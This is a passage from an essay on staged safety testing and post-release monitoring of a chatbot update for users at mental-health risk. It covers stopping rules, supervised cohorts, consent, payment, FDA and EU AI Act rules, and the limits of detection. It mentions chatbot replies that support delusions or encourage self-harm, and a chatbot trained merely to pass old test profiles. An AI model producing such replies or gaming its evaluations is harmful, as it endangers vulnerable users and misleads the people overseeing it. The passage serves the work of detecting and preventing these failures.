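| 1 | Simulated users based on real symptom profiles, in short and long conversations | Clinicians confirm that a reply supported a delusion or encouraged self-harm, or any profile gets worse replies than from the old version |
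| 2 | Clinicians and actors playing written cases | The same kinds of reply, or a danger that actors reveal and the chatbot repeatedly misses |
| 3 | 30 adults with a history of psychosis, then 70 more, then 200 more | A dangerous reply, or a serious harm that independent reviewers think the chatbot probably contributed to |
| 4 | 1% of ordinary users, then 10%, then 50% | Crises among users at risk rise above a limit set from the old version's results |

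After a halt in stage 1, the company would fix the fault and test again with new profiles. Otherwise, the company might only teach the chatbot to pass tests that use the old profiles.

The adults in stage 3 would already use a chatbot, have a clinician who knows about the test, and not be in acute crisis. Staff would read each reply to the first 30 users before they saw it, and each reply to the next 70 within an hour. The final 200 would have automatic alerts and a weekly call, which is closer to ordinary use. Staff would also phone anyone who stopped writing.

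Starting small saves people from harm. If the new version seriously harmed 2% of these users, testing all 300 at once would harm about six. Testing them in three groups, and stopping after any group in which someone was seriously harmed, would harm about two on average. The chance of seeing no serious harm would be 55% in the first 30 users, 13% in the first 100 and 0.2% in all 300.

That calculation assumes that supervision doesn't prevent the harm. In practice it should, just as regular blood tests protected the patients in RALES, so staff should count every dangerous reply they intercept as though it had reached the user. Dangerous replies are also more common than injuries, so a smaller group can reveal the problem. If one conversation in 200 contains such a reply, 30 people with ten conversations each have a 78% chance of getting at least one, probably before anybody is hurt.

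Even if all goes well, the results of stage 3 apply to adults who have a clinician and agreed to take part. The plan still provides little evidence about teenagers, people in acute crisis or people with undiagnosed illnesses.

### Protection during the test and after it

Keeping vulnerable people out of a test protects them during the test. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be able to weigh the risks, and would bear them in a test that benefits the company. If a test led to a suicide, an apology and compensation could not remedy the harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that simulation lets researchers study conversations that would be unethical to set up with real patients.

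The argument for including them is that excluding them may only postpone their exposure. If the 2% harm rate applied to 100,000 vulnerable people after a full release, 2,000 would be harmed, with no staff reading the replies and perhaps nobody aware of the cause. Doctors have similarly long had to prescribe medicines to pregnant women with little evidence.

This argument holds only if the product will reach people at risk anyway. A company could refuse to offer them an untested chatbot, which would avoid both harms if it worked. Companies can partly do this with a prescription drug, since a doctor decides who gets it. It is much harder with a chatbot, as the number of 9-year-olds using AI shows. Including people at risk is hardest to justify for a product they could easily do without. It is easiest to justify when they already use the old version, stand-ins have revealed no serious fault,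 and the test gives them more protection than they would otherwise have.

Consent requirements protect participants but also change who takes part. Cha and colleagues note that research with young people often requires a parent's permission, which makes those at highest risk the least likely to be represented. A teenager whose parent is the problem can hardly ask that parent for permission. An ethics committee could sometimes allow another responsible adult to give it instead, but many companies test products without such a committee. The doctors' ratings in SIM-VAIL, which Microsoft funded, counted as product development rather than research on human subjects. That seems reasonable for doctors reading transcripts, but classifying a live test on suicidal users the same way could leave it without any outside review.

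If payment is too low, only people with time to spare can take part, but if it is too high, people who need the money may accept risks they would otherwise refuse or conceal an illness that would exclude them. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, which may be acceptable for a short task about an imaginary patient but not for weeks of exposure to a risky product. It would help to pay participants an ordinary wage for their time, cover their expenses, and pay them in full even if they leave early or the company halts the test. Then nobody would have to stay in the test or hide a bad reaction to get the money. Bean and colleagues partly did this by paying participants whose sessions failed for technical reasons.

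### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The FDA's 2020 guidance on the diversity of clinical trials advises sponsors to review each exclusion in a late-stage trial and drop those that serve neither safety nor the study's aims. A 2022 law requires a plan with enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity for most phase 3 trials, but it applies only to those that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA issues final guidance. The agency published a draft of that guidance in June 2024, took it off its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order. Sponsors should check the draft's current status before relying on it. These rules concern drugs and medical devices, so they don't cover a general-purpose chatbot.

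Article 60 of the EU's AI Act covers real-world tests of AI systems for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, so many chatbot pilots fall outside it too. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority, which in most cases has 30 days to object. The test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests, and can leave at any time. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must suspend the test if the danger can't be reduced immediately.

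The article allows vulnerable people to take part if the developer appropriately protects those who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It doesn't require their inclusion, so a company could comply without testing on any vulnerable people. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 60. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, so developers need to check the dates in the amended text.

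### Watching after release

Some harms will get past every stage, and monitoring after release is the last chance to find them. Reports from ordinary use revealed myocarditis after the Covid-19 vaccines, and hospital records revealed the harm from spironolactone. Both times, someone outside the original trial could see the cases and knew who had received the product.

A chatbot company sees the conversations but usually not what happens to the user. For example, OpenAI estimated that bad responses to suicidal users fell by 65% in real use, but this measures what ChatGPT wrote, not how many people attempted suicide. A hospital may record a suicide attempt without asking whether the patient used a chatbot. Linking the two kinds of record could reveal a lot, but it would also create a file of very private information that many users would have good reason to fear.

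The company may also misread its own figures. OpenAI warns that its tools keep changing, so later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. Suppose a detector that caught 50% of dangerous conversations improves to 80%. The company will count 60% more of them even if the true number hasn't changed. If the company updates the chatbot in the same month, it may blame the new version for an increase that came from better detection. It can avoid this by running the new detector on old conversations, if it has kept them.

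Once everyone has the new version, no comparison group remains. The company could leave a small random share of users on the old version for a few months, unless it already has good evidence that the new one is safer. This would help it detect slow harms, such as growing dependence, though a 1% group would contain too few vulnerable people to reveal a small increase in a rare harm.

Companies can't monitor conversations with models that people download and run privately. Even on a company's own service, people may hide problems if they know they are being monitored. Cha and colleagues note that children may withhold sensitive information without a promise of confidentiality. A teenager who fears that a chatbot will alert a parent may move to another product or stop mentioning the problem, and either would look like an improvement in the company's figures.
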